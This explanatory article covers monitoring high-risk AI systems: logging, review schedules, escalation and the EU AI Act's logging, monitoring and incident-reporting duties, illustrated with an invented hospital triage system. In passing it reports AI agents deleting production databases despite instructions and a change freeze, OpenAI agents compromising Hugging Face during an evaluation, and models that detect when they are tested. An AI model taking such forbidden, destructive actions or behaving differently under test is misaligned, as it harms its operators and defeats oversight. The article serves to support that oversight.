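# Monitoring high-risk AI systems for anomalies: logs, review schedules and escalation

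## What it means to monitor a high-risk AI system

Monitoring an AI system means regularly comparing its behaviour in use with stated expectations and acting on the differences. It matters most for high-risk AI systems, whose failure can seriously harm people's health, safety or rights. Examples include software that ranks job applicants or decides which emergency patient a doctor sees first. Two organisations usually share the work. The provider develops the system, or pays someone to develop it, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer, such as a hospital that has bought the system, uses it in its own work.

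Many deployers do little monitoring. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment*, a systematic review, cites a national sample in which 58.1% of US hospitals monitored their AI after installing it in 2024, most of them without continuous checks for gradual change. The practice is also recent. In *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, the chief medical informatics officer of a large academic hospital recalled that "about five years ago, we weren't monitoring anything". The hospital's first remedy was an annual check.

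### A log is not monitoring

A log is an automatic, time-stamped record of what a system received, did and produced. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it more broadly as "a record of the events occurring within an organization's systems and networks". Under either definition, people can use a log to reconstruct past events, even if nobody opened it until after an incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) says that to work out why an AI agent caused an incident, an investigator needs information that includes activity logs, the system's documentation and details of the tools the agent used.

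Monitoring means checking a system against an expectation. NIST's *monitoring* entry describes checking that aims to identify "change from the performance level required or expected", so someone must first write down the expected level. An expectation based on measurements of the system's normal behaviour is a baseline, which people compare with its later behaviour. The NIST entry covers only identifying the change, but a workable definition for a system that can hurt people must also include a duty to act. Monitoring need not be constant. In NIST's *information security continuous monitoring (ISCM)* entry, "continuous" means often enough to support decisions about risk.

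Keeping logs is a separate job from using them, and guidance can cover one without the other. The draft planning guide on NIST's *Log Management* page aims to help organisations get the log data they need, but it places "making use of log data" out of scope. That limit is sensible for a planning guide, but an organisation that only followed the guide would have good logs without monitoring them.

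OpenAI's recent disclosures show how long a record of misbehavior can go unnoticed. By mid-October 2026, the company had published 19 cases of AI agents misbehaving. Most dated from May or June, but OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). One case occurred on 26 June, and OpenAI found it in September. The company could then quote the model's written reasoning from the episode, so the evidence had existed all summer.

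### Which uses count as high-risk

The EU AI Act's *Annex III* lists high-risk uses of AI, which include hiring, promotion and dismissal, credit scoring, the pricing of life and health insurance, eligibility for public benefits, and admission to schools and universities. The list also covers several police uses, border control, the courts, and safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. According to *High-risk AI systems*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, an AI system is also high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside body to assess that product before sale. Medical devices can qualify this way. The Act's *Article 6*, which contains both rules, applies to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to regulated products from 2 August 2028.

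Small differences in what a system does can determine whether it is legally high-risk. In its worked examples, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treats software that classifies emergency calls by urgency as high-risk, but not software that only transcribes them. Systems outside the legal list can also be dangerous. A coding agent with access to a hospital's live patient records would probably fall outside Annex III but could still do a great deal of harm.

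### An invented hospital

The example used from here on is an imaginary hospital whose emergency department receives 400 patients a day. As each patient arrives, an AI system reads the age, vital signs, main complaint and medical history, and within seconds it shows the nurse an urgency score from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The nurse makes the decision and may depart from the score. The hospital can tell whether the score was right only days later, once it knows who needed intensive care or surgery and who died. This information is the ground truth, the correct answer or real outcome against which people can judge an output. For some patients, the hospital never learns it. The hospital is the deployer, and the provider is an outside supplier that can update the model. The system would count as high-risk because the Commission's draft examples include AI that prioritises emergency-department patients.

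Real systems are much like this. Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, some of whom work for the vendor, studied one such system over 170,723 visits to three US emergency departments in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (2026). The system predicts critical illness, emergency surgery and admission, then uses the probabilities to recommend a level from 1 to 5. The nurse can disagree with the recommendation. Their figures imply that about a quarter of visits fell into levels 1 and 2. In the invented hospital, that would be roughly 100 patients a day for whom a falsely reassuring score could be dangerous.

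### From event to correction

Suppose that at 2 a.m. on a Tuesday, a software change breaks a data link and blood-oxygen readings stop reaching the system. The model treats a missing reading as normal, so some patients who are short of breath get reassuring scores. There are eight steps between this failure and its repair.

1. Event: the readings stop, and the first patient gets a wrong score.
2. Record: the log stores each score together with the inputs behind it, blanks included.
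3. Signal: a program turns the records into a figure that someone can watch, here the share of patients scored without an oxygen reading. The baseline is 3%. The figure is now close to 100%.
4. Alert: the figure crosses a threshold, and a message goes to a person whose job is to respond.
5. Triage: that person makes the first judgement of whether the alert is real, how serious it is and who should handle it. (The word comes from emergency medicine. In monitoring it refers to sorting alerts, even in a hospital.)
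6. Escalation: the analyst passes the matter, within a set time, to someone with more authority or expertise. In this case it is the senior doctor on duty, who may switch the score off.
7. Action: the doctor switches it off, and the nurses assess patients unaided.
8. Correction: technicians restore the link, staff reassess the patients scored since two o'clock, and the provider changes the model so that it gives no score without an oxygen reading.

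The harm stops only at the seventh link, so if any earlier link fails, patients are no better off than they would be with no monitoring. If the log keeps scores but not inputs, nobody can calculate the share of blanks. The alert may go to the mailbox of someone who left in spring. The analyst may mistake it for routine maintenance, or the doctor may agree that something is wrong but have no authority to switch anything off. A failure at the last link is harder to notice. The score comes back on, but the model still reads blanks as normal, so the next software change brings the fault back.

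A little arithmetic shows what delay costs. Let *p* be the share of patients whose score the fault changes, *D* the detection delay in days (the time from the start of a fault to the moment a responsible person knows of it), and *R* the days from then until action. The number of patients with a wrong score is

400 × *p* × (*D* + *R*).

If *p* is 5%, the fault affects 20 patients a day. If detection takes two weeks and the response takes another day, it affects 300 in total. Cutting the response to an hour would only reduce the total to about 281, because detection accounts for nearly all of the delay.

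A longer chain is also more likely to fail. There are six handovers between the event and the action, and if each works 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain works only about 74% of the time (0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74). If a fault persists, the chain gets another chance to catch it the next day, which helps when a handover failed by chance but not when it fails every day because nobody reads the mailbox.

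OpenAI had this problem in July 2026, when its models compromised a production environment at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI admitted that early signs "could have triggered an earlier response", according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. One precaution is to decide on the response in advance. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a review of AI in pathology laboratories, recommends warning and stop thresholds that trigger an investigation, an escalation, a temporary suspension or a supervised update. It also recommends a plan for rolling back each update. The person on duty then has to recognise that a threshold has been crossed, which is easier than working out a policy during an incident.

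### Kinds of anomaly

An anomaly is a departure from a system's expected behaviour, inputs or effects that needs an explanation, whether or not harm has occurred. The system may still be working correctly. For example, a wave of influenza would raise the share of urgent scores in the hospital because more patients would need urgent care.

The lost oxygen readings are a technical fault, in which a component stopped working at a particular moment and the figures jumped. Drift is a slower change in a system's inputs, or in how those inputs relate to correct outputs, and often nothing has broken. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months and found that more and more inputs were missing when the models ran. In the two acute-care systems, the missing inputs were mainly recent vital signs, pending laboratory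 results and notes that staff had not yet completed. For one of these systems, the link between missing inputs and worsening risk estimates was about eight times as strong as the link with changes in patient demographics (standardised coefficients of −0.42 and −0.05). These associations do not prove a cause, but they suggest monitoring how staff record data as well as patient demographics.

Some harmful patterns are visible only across many cases. Suppose the hospital's system places women with chest pain one urgency level lower than men with the same readings. Each score would look defensible to a nurse, and the pattern would appear only when someone grouped several hundred scores by sex. Such shifts can be large. In the departments that Levin and colleagues studied, the share of patients in the two least urgent levels rose from 23.9% to 35.4% after the tool was introduced. The researchers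 count that as a gain in efficiency because it sent more people to fast-track care, but a harmful shift of the same size would be just as hard to see from the triage desk.

People can misuse a model that is working as designed. A receptionist might learn that typing "chest pain" moves a patient up the queue, and do so for a friend. A check of only the model's accuracy could miss this.

The last kind concerns agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running commands or changing files, and that can act outside their instructions. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that a coding agent deleted a company's production database, although its instructions ruled out destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. Fortune (2025) described a similar deletion, during a freeze on changes,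 by an agent that had been told to wait for human approval. An agent's delete command may run without anyone checking it first, unlike a wrong urgency score, which a nurse sees before it affects a patient. The harm then occurs as soon as the command runs, so reviewing the record afterwards can only limit further damage.

### Why testing and auditing do not replace it

Testing before release checks whether a system is fit for use by running it on chosen cases, usually with known answers. An audit checks at intervals whether an organisation has followed its rules, and outsiders often carry it out. The hospital's auditors might ask in March for proof that somebody read October's alerts. Both are useful, but neither would have caught the missing oxygen readings on that Tuesday.

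Kopanitsa's study is good evidence that AI systems need monitoring even after thorough testing. All four systems had passed validation, and afterwards nobody altered the models, their thresholds or their intended use. System A predicted which inpatients would move to intensive care within 24 hours. At validation its calibration slope, which compares predicted risks with observed frequencies, was 1.01, where 1 is ideal. It fell to 0.88 in the first six months and to 0.71 after that. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, with high risks overestimated and low risks underestimated. The system's ability to rank patients declined less. Its AUROC, the chance that a patient who deteriorates has a higher score than one who does not, fell from 0.82 at validation to 0.81 in the first six months and 0.78 after that. Someone monitoring only AUROC would therefore have seen almost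 no change for half a year.

A longer test before release could not have found this decline, because the conditions that caused it did not yet exist. Rerunning the original test later would not have found it either, because the same model would have produced much the same result on the same stored cases. Tests also have limits on the day of release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) points out that they mostly take place in controlled settings and that some models can detect when they are being tested. When the hospital's provider updates the model, the old test results describe a version that is no longer running.

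How often systems decay is less certain. Kopanitsa studied four systems in one organisation, and the one in outpatient clinics lost little of its ranking ability (0.84 to 0.82). *High Time for Pathology AI* cites work by Vela and colleagues, who found degradation in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset. The review warns against reading that figure as the share of clinical tools that will fail, and it calls decay a risk rather than a certainty. Monitoring is still justified because a deployer cannot reliably tell in advance which systems will keep performing well.

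Waiting for outcomes is a poor way to detect problems because it takes too long. One of Kopanitsa's systems estimates emergency department and ward patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the outcomes typically arrive 3 to 14 days later. With the same lag, the invented hospital would score another 1,200 to 5,600 patients before it could check one day's scores against what happened. Missing and late inputs are visible at the time of scoring, and in Kopanitsa's data they changed before the risk estimates worsened or at the same time.

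## What the law requires on logs, monitoring and incident reports

The EU AI Act treats recording and monitoring as separate duties. A hospital that stored every urgency score, along with a record of any missing oxygen readings, would have met the duty to record. It would still have to monitor the system, and the provider would have to analyse how the system performs in use. The Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months but sets no general interval for reviewing them.

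### Recording

According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk AI system must be designed to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by both the provider and the deployer. Article 12 sets minimum contents for the logs only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. These include the start and end of each use and the input data that led to a match. For other systems, the provider has to work out which events are relevant. A triage log that held scores without their inputs would probably fall short, because nobody could use it to find the missing oxygen readings. But the provider could dispute this, since Article 12 doesn't explicitly require a triage system to log inputs.

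Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise.

In the invented hospital, six months of logs would cover about 73,000 patients. That is enough to reconstruct the night when the oxygen readings stopped, but it may be too little to detect slow drift. In one system Kopanitsa studied, the larger decline came after the first six months. A hospital that deleted its logs at six months would by then have lost the early records it needed for comparison. A "suitable" period for such a system is arguably longer, but six months is the only figure in the legal text.

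### Monitoring

Article 26(5), as given on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires deployers to monitor the system's operation on the basis of the provider's instructions and, where relevant, to inform the provider. If deployers have reason to think that using the system as instructed could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national body that polices products on sale) without undue delay, and suspend use.

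The duty to suspend does not depend on harm, so a doctor who learns that the model reads blanks as normal does not have to wait until a patient is injured. The hospital therefore needs someone on duty who can switch the score off. Article 26(2) supports this by requiring that the people who oversee the system have the necessary competence, training and authority. The hospital would gain little by arguing that the duty to suspend never arises because a broken data link is not use "in accordance with the instructions", since Article 26(1) obliges it to follow those instructions.

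Article 26(5) ties the hospital's monitoring to the provider's manual, which is a weakness. If the manual never mentions missing vital signs, the hospital could follow it and never check for them. Monitoring by banks and other financial institutions is even less closely tied to the AI system, because they fulfil the duty by complying with the internal governance rules in financial services law.

The provider's duty is more demanding. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the current text of Article 72. The provider must run a "post-market monitoring system", the Act's term for everything a provider does to learn from a system in use. It must "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data" on performance throughout the system's lifetime, so that it can judge whether the system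 still meets the Act's requirements. Storing data without analysing it does not satisfy that wording. The provider must also write a monitoring plan and include it in the technical documentation, which authorities can inspect.

The hospital holds much of the data that the provider of the triage system needs. The provider does not know which patients went to intensive care, and the hospital has to inform it only "where relevant". So their contract needs to specify which figures the hospital sends and when.

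Article 72 requires monitoring to be proportionate to the nature of the technology and the system's risks. Neither Article 72 nor Article 26 sets an interval between reviews, although some sector rules do. The interval must still be proportionate, so a provider could hardly defend an annual review of a system that scores 400 emergency patients a day. For software that a university uses once a year, a review after each admissions round might be enough.

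The Act originally required the Commission to adopt a binding implementing act by 2 February 2026, with a template for the monitoring plan and a list of required elements. Lawmakers removed that requirement in July 2026. The Commission must now publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the main requirements start to apply. A provider that waits for the template will have little time to write a plan and even less to measure a baseline.

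### When the duties apply

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of the rules for high-risk AI systems. Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain Articles 6, 12, 19 and 26, would have applied to most of these systems from 2 August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to the regulated products covered by Annex I. The European Union attributed the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. Annex III covers the triage of emergency patients, so on a plain reading the rules apply to the invented hospital's system from 2 December 2027, even if it is also a medical device.

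Articles 72 and 73, on the provider's monitoring and on incident reports, have formally been in force since 2 August 2026. They are in Chapter IX, which the amended Article 113 does not postpone, so the general start date applies. For regulated products, this is earlier than under the old text, which delayed Article 6(1) "and the corresponding obligations" until August 2027. The new text drops the quoted words. Digital Policy Alert's *European Union*, an entry in a tracker of digital regulation, accordingly lists both articles as applicable to providers of Annex I, Section A products since 2 August 2026.

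In practice, the two articles probably bind few providers yet. Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, does not apply until the later dates, and Article 72 has the provider check compliance with requirements that are not yet in force. Under the transitional rule in Article 111(2), if a high-risk AI system was on the market before the Chapter III date, the Act covers its operators only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. This rule applies to any high-risk system on sale today. An authority could still read Article 113 literally, and the text gives that reading some support. But a provider with an unchanged system has the better argument, at least until December 2027.

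The transitional rule could matter for much longer than the postponement. According to the regulation's recitals, which explain the reasons behind its articles, one lawful sale before the cut-off is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. A provider could therefore still be selling an old triage model in 2029 without the Act's logging or monitoring duties. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030, which may cover those in public hospitals. Systems in private hospitals have no such deadline, so a hospital's contract with the provider may be the only way to secure the same logging and monitoring.

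Another amendment might give some manufacturers, such as those of medical devices, relief from the Act's rules on logs but not from their duty to monitor. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equivalent protection. In those cases it may limit the application of Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which include the logging rules in Articles 12 and 19 but not Articles 26, 72 or 73.

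### Reporting serious incidents

A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to a person's death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Because indirect harm counts, a case at the hospital can meet this definition even though the nurse makes the decision, for example if the nurse leaves a patient waiting because of a falsely reassuring score and the patient suffers serious harm.

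Article 73 obliges the provider to report to the authority in the country where the incident occurred. The time limits depend on what happened.

| What happened | When the provider must report at once | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | On establishing a causal link with the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one | 15 days after the provider (or, where applicable, the deployer) learns of the incident |
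| A person's death | On establishing or suspecting a causal link | 10 days after the provider (or, where applicable, the deployer) learns of the incident |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement (broadly, a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states) | On becoming aware of it | 2 days after the provider (or, where applicable, the deployer) learns of it |

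The outer time limits for reporting in Article 73 all start from awareness of the incident. If the fault at the hospital harms a patient in January and nobody opens the log until April, the provider can report up to 15 days after that discovery without breaking the limit. Article 73 therefore limits the time between learning of an incident and reporting it, but not the time taken to detect it. Only the monitoring duties address detection delay, and they set no specific time limit.

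The words "where applicable, the deployer" may mean that the provider's reporting period starts when the hospital learns of an incident, or they may cover only cases in which the hospital itself has to report. A cautious provider would assume the first. On that reading, if the hospital spends ten days discussing a serious injury internally, the provider has only five days left to report it.

Under Article 26(5), a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform first the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it cannot reach the provider, it takes over the duties in Article 73. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*, a law firm's summary of the Commission's draft guidance, puts the wait for the provider at 24 hours. The first report can be incomplete if a complete one follows, so an unfinished investigation does not justify failing to report.

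After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate it, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, but it does not need their permission. In the hospital, the doctor can still switch the score off at once, since that does not change the model. The provider should inform the authority before it changes how the model handles blanks, and should keep a copy of the old version with its logs. Although the restriction strictly covers investigations and not repairs, it would be risky to make a repair before informing the authority, because the Act counts corrective action as part of the investigation.

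The duty to suspend in Article 26(5) protects patients, whereas these time limits do not make them safer while the system keeps running. At the earlier example's rate of 20 wrong scores a day, a 15-day wait would add another 300. The duty to suspend also covers faults that have not yet hurt anyone, which Article 73 does not.

A special rule for medical devices affects many hospitals. If the triage system is a device under EU medical-device law, or a safety component of one, Article 73(10) limits AI Act reports to infringements of fundamental-rights obligations. A death would fall under the Medical Device Regulation's reporting system, which has its own deadlines of 15, 10 and 2 days. The AI Act report would cover a problem like the less urgent scores for women with chest pain, which the hospital can find only by comparing groups of patients.

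The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, is now the sole supervisor of systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider or group, and of those integrated into very large online platforms or search engines. The AI Office will receive the serious incident reports for these systems. National authorities still supervise AI in regulated products.

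The European Commission's guidance on reporting serious incidents was due by 2 August 2025. It published a draft on 26 September 2025 and invited comments until 7 November, according to its consultation page, *AI Act* (2025). In *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but the text still appears to be a draft, so the 24-hour waiting time is a sensible planning figure and not a settled rule. The draft's examples of incidents and malfunctions include misclassifications, drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour, according to Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance*. Staff will notice downtime, but they can easily miss a drop in accuracy unless someone is measuring it.

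### The United States and frontier developers

US federal agencies have a comparable monitoring duty under memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. The memorandum sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI (roughly, AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety). Agencies must monitor these systems continually for poor performance and adverse effects, with periodic human review where feasible. They had a year to comply, and they must stop using any system that does not meet the practices unless it has a waiver.

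Like the AI Act, M-25-21 as issued does not set a review interval. The 2024 memorandum it replaced required human review at least once a year. M-25-21 also has no equivalent of Article 73's deadlines for reporting to an outside authority. It binds only federal agencies, so it covers a veterans' hospital run by the federal government but not a private hospital.

Separate laws cover the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, often called frontier developers. As of July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California followed with SB 53 in September 2025, and New York with the RAISE Act in December.

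Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. A voluntary code of practice sets the deadlines in days. The table gives the time limits in the EU code and in the California and New York laws, as published or enacted in 2025.

| Rules | Time limit for the first report | What starts the clock |
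|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | The developer discovers the incident, or discovers the imminent risk |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred |
| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The provider becomes aware of its model's involvement |

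In both New York and California, the time limit for reporting an incident starts when the developer learns of it. New York then allows 72 hours, and California usually allows 15 days. A developer that finds a June incident in September, as OpenAI did with one of its agents, could meet either limit by reporting it the same day.

The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how much can depend on which rules cover an event. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI revealed that agents built on its own models had caused it during an internal evaluation. Arnold and Llerena (2026), who recount the case in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that it shows the need for better information-sharing requirements.

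OpenAI also informed the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Commission can ask such questions before a company files a report, but it then has to learn of a possible incident some other way.

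### Flexible duties and unread logs

When EU lawmakers dropped the binding template for monitoring plans, they wanted providers to have monitoring "tailored to their organisation" and considered uniform conditions justified only where strictly necessary. Flexibility makes practical sense because no single review schedule suits every system. A fixed monthly review, for example, would be dangerously slow for emergency triage and pointless for software that runs once a year, and staff who have to complete pointless reviews soon learn to do so without thinking. Many manufacturers also already have monitoring plans under product law, and Article 72(4) allows them to add the AI Act's elements to those plans instead of running a second system.

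Critics on the other side complain that flexible duties let an organisation pass off stored logs as monitoring. An inspector can confirm in minutes whether the hospital has kept six months of logs, but has to judge whether it has monitored the system, and the hospital can point to a dashboard that nobody has opened for months. Compliance staff with limited time will tend to prioritise log retention because it has a numerical requirement.

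The complaint misreads the law on providers. Article 72 requires them to analyse data, and a provider that only stores it is in breach. The provider's plan also makes this duty easier to enforce. If the plan promises a weekly check of missing inputs and there is no trace of one for three months, an authority can hold the provider to the plan without arguing about what is proportionate. Providers could get round this by writing vague plans. The Commission's template could make that harder by including spaces for the review interval, the thresholds and the name of the person responsible. Because the template will be voluntary, authorities would still have to challenge plans that leave those details out.

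The complaint is much stronger against deployers. Article 26 requires the hospital to monitor the system, but not to write a monitoring plan or keep evidence that anyone has done the monitoring. If the provider's instructions lack detail, an inspector may have little to compare the hospital's conduct with. The hospital can close most of that gap by writing down its review interval, naming a reviewer and recording each review, including those that find nothing.

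## What logs leave out and why stored logs go unread

A hospital can name a reviewer, set a review interval and still miss a fault because its log leaves out the facts that would reveal it. The AI Act leaves most decisions about what to log to the provider. aai-institute's *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to the Act, suggests working backwards from each risk. The provider asks its developers whether they could use existing logs to trace the events leading to the risk. If not, it defines new events to record.

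### What a useful entry contains

Besides the time and a case number, a useful record of one decision holds:

- the input, or a reference to a stored copy of it
- the version of the model and of its configuration
- the output
- the model's confidence in that output
- any tools the system called, such as a database search
- what the human did with the output
- the later outcome, which someone adds once it is known

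ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft international standard on AI logging, divides a log entry into a timestamp, a source, an event type, the content and a severity label. Its examples of event types include a user overriding the system.

The two entries below describe the same patient, on visit 30917. The hospital's system scored the patient at 02:41 on the Tuesday when the oxygen readings stopped.

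| Part of the record | Good entry | Poor entry | What the poor entry leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Age 67, short of breath, pulse 112, blood oxygen missing; link to a copy of the medical history as it stood at 02:41 | None | Did the model have an oxygen reading? |
| Version | Model 4.2.1, configuration 17 | "Triage model" | Did the fault begin with an update? |
| Output | Urgency 4 | Urgency 4 | Nothing |
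| Confidence | 58% for level 4, 31% for level 3 | None | Was this a borderline case? |
| Tools called | Patient records: answered. Vital-signs link: no reply | "Completed, no errors" | Which component failed? |
| Human action | Nurse opened the score at 02:42 and assigned level 2 at 02:44, noting "looks breathless" | None | Did the score affect the patient's care? |
| Outcome | Added on Friday: moved to intensive care at 05:10 on Tuesday | None | Was the score wrong? |

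The poor entry accurately records that the system was running and gave the patient a 4. A few hundred such entries might show that reassuring scores had become more common, but not whether the cause was a fault or a week with fewer seriously ill patients. After the repair, staff would also have to reassess every patient scored since two o'clock, because the entries would not show which patients had no reading.

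Logging a reference to the input instead of a copy saves space, but the reference has to lead to the data as they were at the time of scoring. Hospital staff often complete records later. If a nurse typed in the oxygen reading at 02:50, after scoring, and the log pointed to the live patient record, a reviewer the next day would see a normal-looking record and conclude that the model had the reading. The log needs to keep the output as well as the input. Rao and colleagues note that an AI agent given the same task twice may produce different results, so rerunning the system may not recover what it did the first time.

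How much each part of a log matters depends on the system. The triage system calls only a couple of tools, but for a coding agent that deletes a database, an investigator mostly wants to see the sequence of commands. Confidence figures can become less accurate over time, as the risk estimates in Kopanitsa's study did, but they are still worth keeping because a sudden fall in average confidence is visible the same day.

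No list of what to log made before launch will be complete. The introduction to the ISO/IEC draft says that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running. A provider should therefore expect to revise the list, especially after an incident that it could not explain from the log.

### The usual gaps

Rao and colleagues' report for NIST, published in March 2026, describes many obstacles to keeping complete records. NIST held three online workshops in April and May 2025, with 33 federal staff, 26 outside experts and 157 participants from its AI Consortium. Two reviewers sorted the participants' comments into themes, and the team did the same with excerpts from 87 papers. Nobody recorded the workshops, so the quotations come from notes. The report is mainly about generative AI, and it collects practitioners' views without measuring how common each problem is.

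**Missing outcomes.** Workshop participants complained that they lacked good ground truth to judge outputs against. A paper cited in the NIST report describes correct labels for systems in use as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that hundreds of US hospitals were using the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial warning system, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers compared the model's predictions with outcomes across 38,455 hospital stays, they found it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians had not noticed because they saw the alerts one patient at a time.

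Even a recorded outcome can mislead. Suppose staff treat a patient within minutes because of a score of 1, and the patient recovers without intensive care. The score then looks like a false alarm. The hospital has to record the treatment as well, or its most useful scores will count as errors.

**Unrecorded overrides.** A nurse who disagrees with a score may enter another urgency level in a different program, so the AI system's log contains only the score and lacks one of the quickest signals available. On the Tuesday of the fault, nurses would probably have raised the urgency of breathless patients far more often than usual within minutes, days before any outcomes came in. Agreement is harder to interpret, because a nurse whose level matches the score may have checked it, accepted it without thinking or never looked at it. Recording when the nurse opened the score at least rules out the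 last possibility.

A system's records can be split between organisations. The provider may hold the model version and the inputs as the model received them, while the hospital holds the overrides and outcomes. Matching these records requires a shared case number and synchronised clocks. Participants in the NIST workshops reported difficulty with logging even within one organisation's distributed infrastructure, where parts of a system run on separate machines and each machine keeps its own records.

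Technical information is harder to get when a third company supplies the underlying model. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank to study a hiring system built on another company's general-purpose model. They argue that the system's provider may be unable to get the technical information it needs to show compliance, and that the deployer may then struggle to oversee the system. Companies withhold some of this information deliberately. A paper cited by NIST points out that privacy promises to business customers can prevent a company from sharing activity logs.

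**Silent version changes.** If the provider updates the model mid-month and the log records only "triage model", the monthly figures mix two systems. Suppose 4% of scores were wrong under the old version and 10% are wrong under the new one. With equal numbers of patients before and after the update, the monthly error rate is 7%, which matches neither version and makes a sudden change look mild. Configuration changes cause the same problem, since a new rule for handling blanks can alter many scores while the model stays the same. One workshop participant described the difficulty of "adapting to rapid releases from vendors", and a deployer cannot adapt to a release it does not know about.

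A complete log entry contains health data, and each extra field adds to the harm if the log leaks. The ISO/IEC draft allows organisations to protect privacy by limiting what they record and how long they keep it, and by removing details that identify people. Monitoring can still work within these limits. To notice the missing oxygen readings, the hospital only needs to record whether a reading arrived for each patient, not the reading itself. If it has to delete patient data, it can still keep daily counts of missing readings, which helps it detect slow drift.

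Other checks do need sensitive details. If the hospital had removed sex and main complaint from its records, it could not find that women with chest pain were getting less urgent scores. It has to decide which comparisons to make before deciding what to delete.

Some AI use leaves no record at all. Workshop participants worried about staff who have an approved AI tool but send some queries to a service through their personal accounts. The employer's log of the approved tool may then be complete and still cover only part of staff's AI use.

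### When a lawful log cannot support oversight

A log with gaps like these may satisfy a legal duty to record events, but Janssen (2026) argues in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, a technical report on AI agents, that it can still fail to support human oversight. The argument covers yes-or-no findings about particular events, such as whether a person was able to intervene. A record is enough to answer such a question only if some procedure applied to its contents would reliably give the right answer, and no procedure can do that if the answer depends on a fact missing from the record.

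Janssen concludes that a record needs labels that connect events to the relevant legal category, such as a label marking a file as confidential. It also needs the relations on which the answer depends, such as which file a message drew on or whether a person's authority was still valid at a given moment.

In Janssen's main example, one AI agent is permitted to read a room of confidential documents about a deal, and another is permitted to send messages to a trading desk. The firm has a problem only if information from the documents reached the traders. A log that lists each action, its time and whether it was allowed does not show whether this happened, even if the log is complete and nobody has tampered with it. An investigator also needs a record of which files the message drew on and which of those files were confidential. Without the confidentiality labels, the investigator might trace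 the message to a file but not recognize the leak.

The same reasoning applies to the hospital. Suppose an inspector asks whether the nurse could have overridden the score for visit 30917. The poor entry doesn't answer this. The good entry shows that the nurse had two minutes between opening the score and assigning a level, and did override it. But for a patient whose nurse accepted the score, the inspector would also need to know whether that nurse had the authority to override it, which is probably recorded in a separate staff file.

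Janssen bases the legal argument for such labels and relations more on Article 14 of the AI Act than on Article 12, and does not claim that Article 12 requires them. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system and intervene, and a record that cannot show whether intervention was possible is not evidence that this requirement was met.

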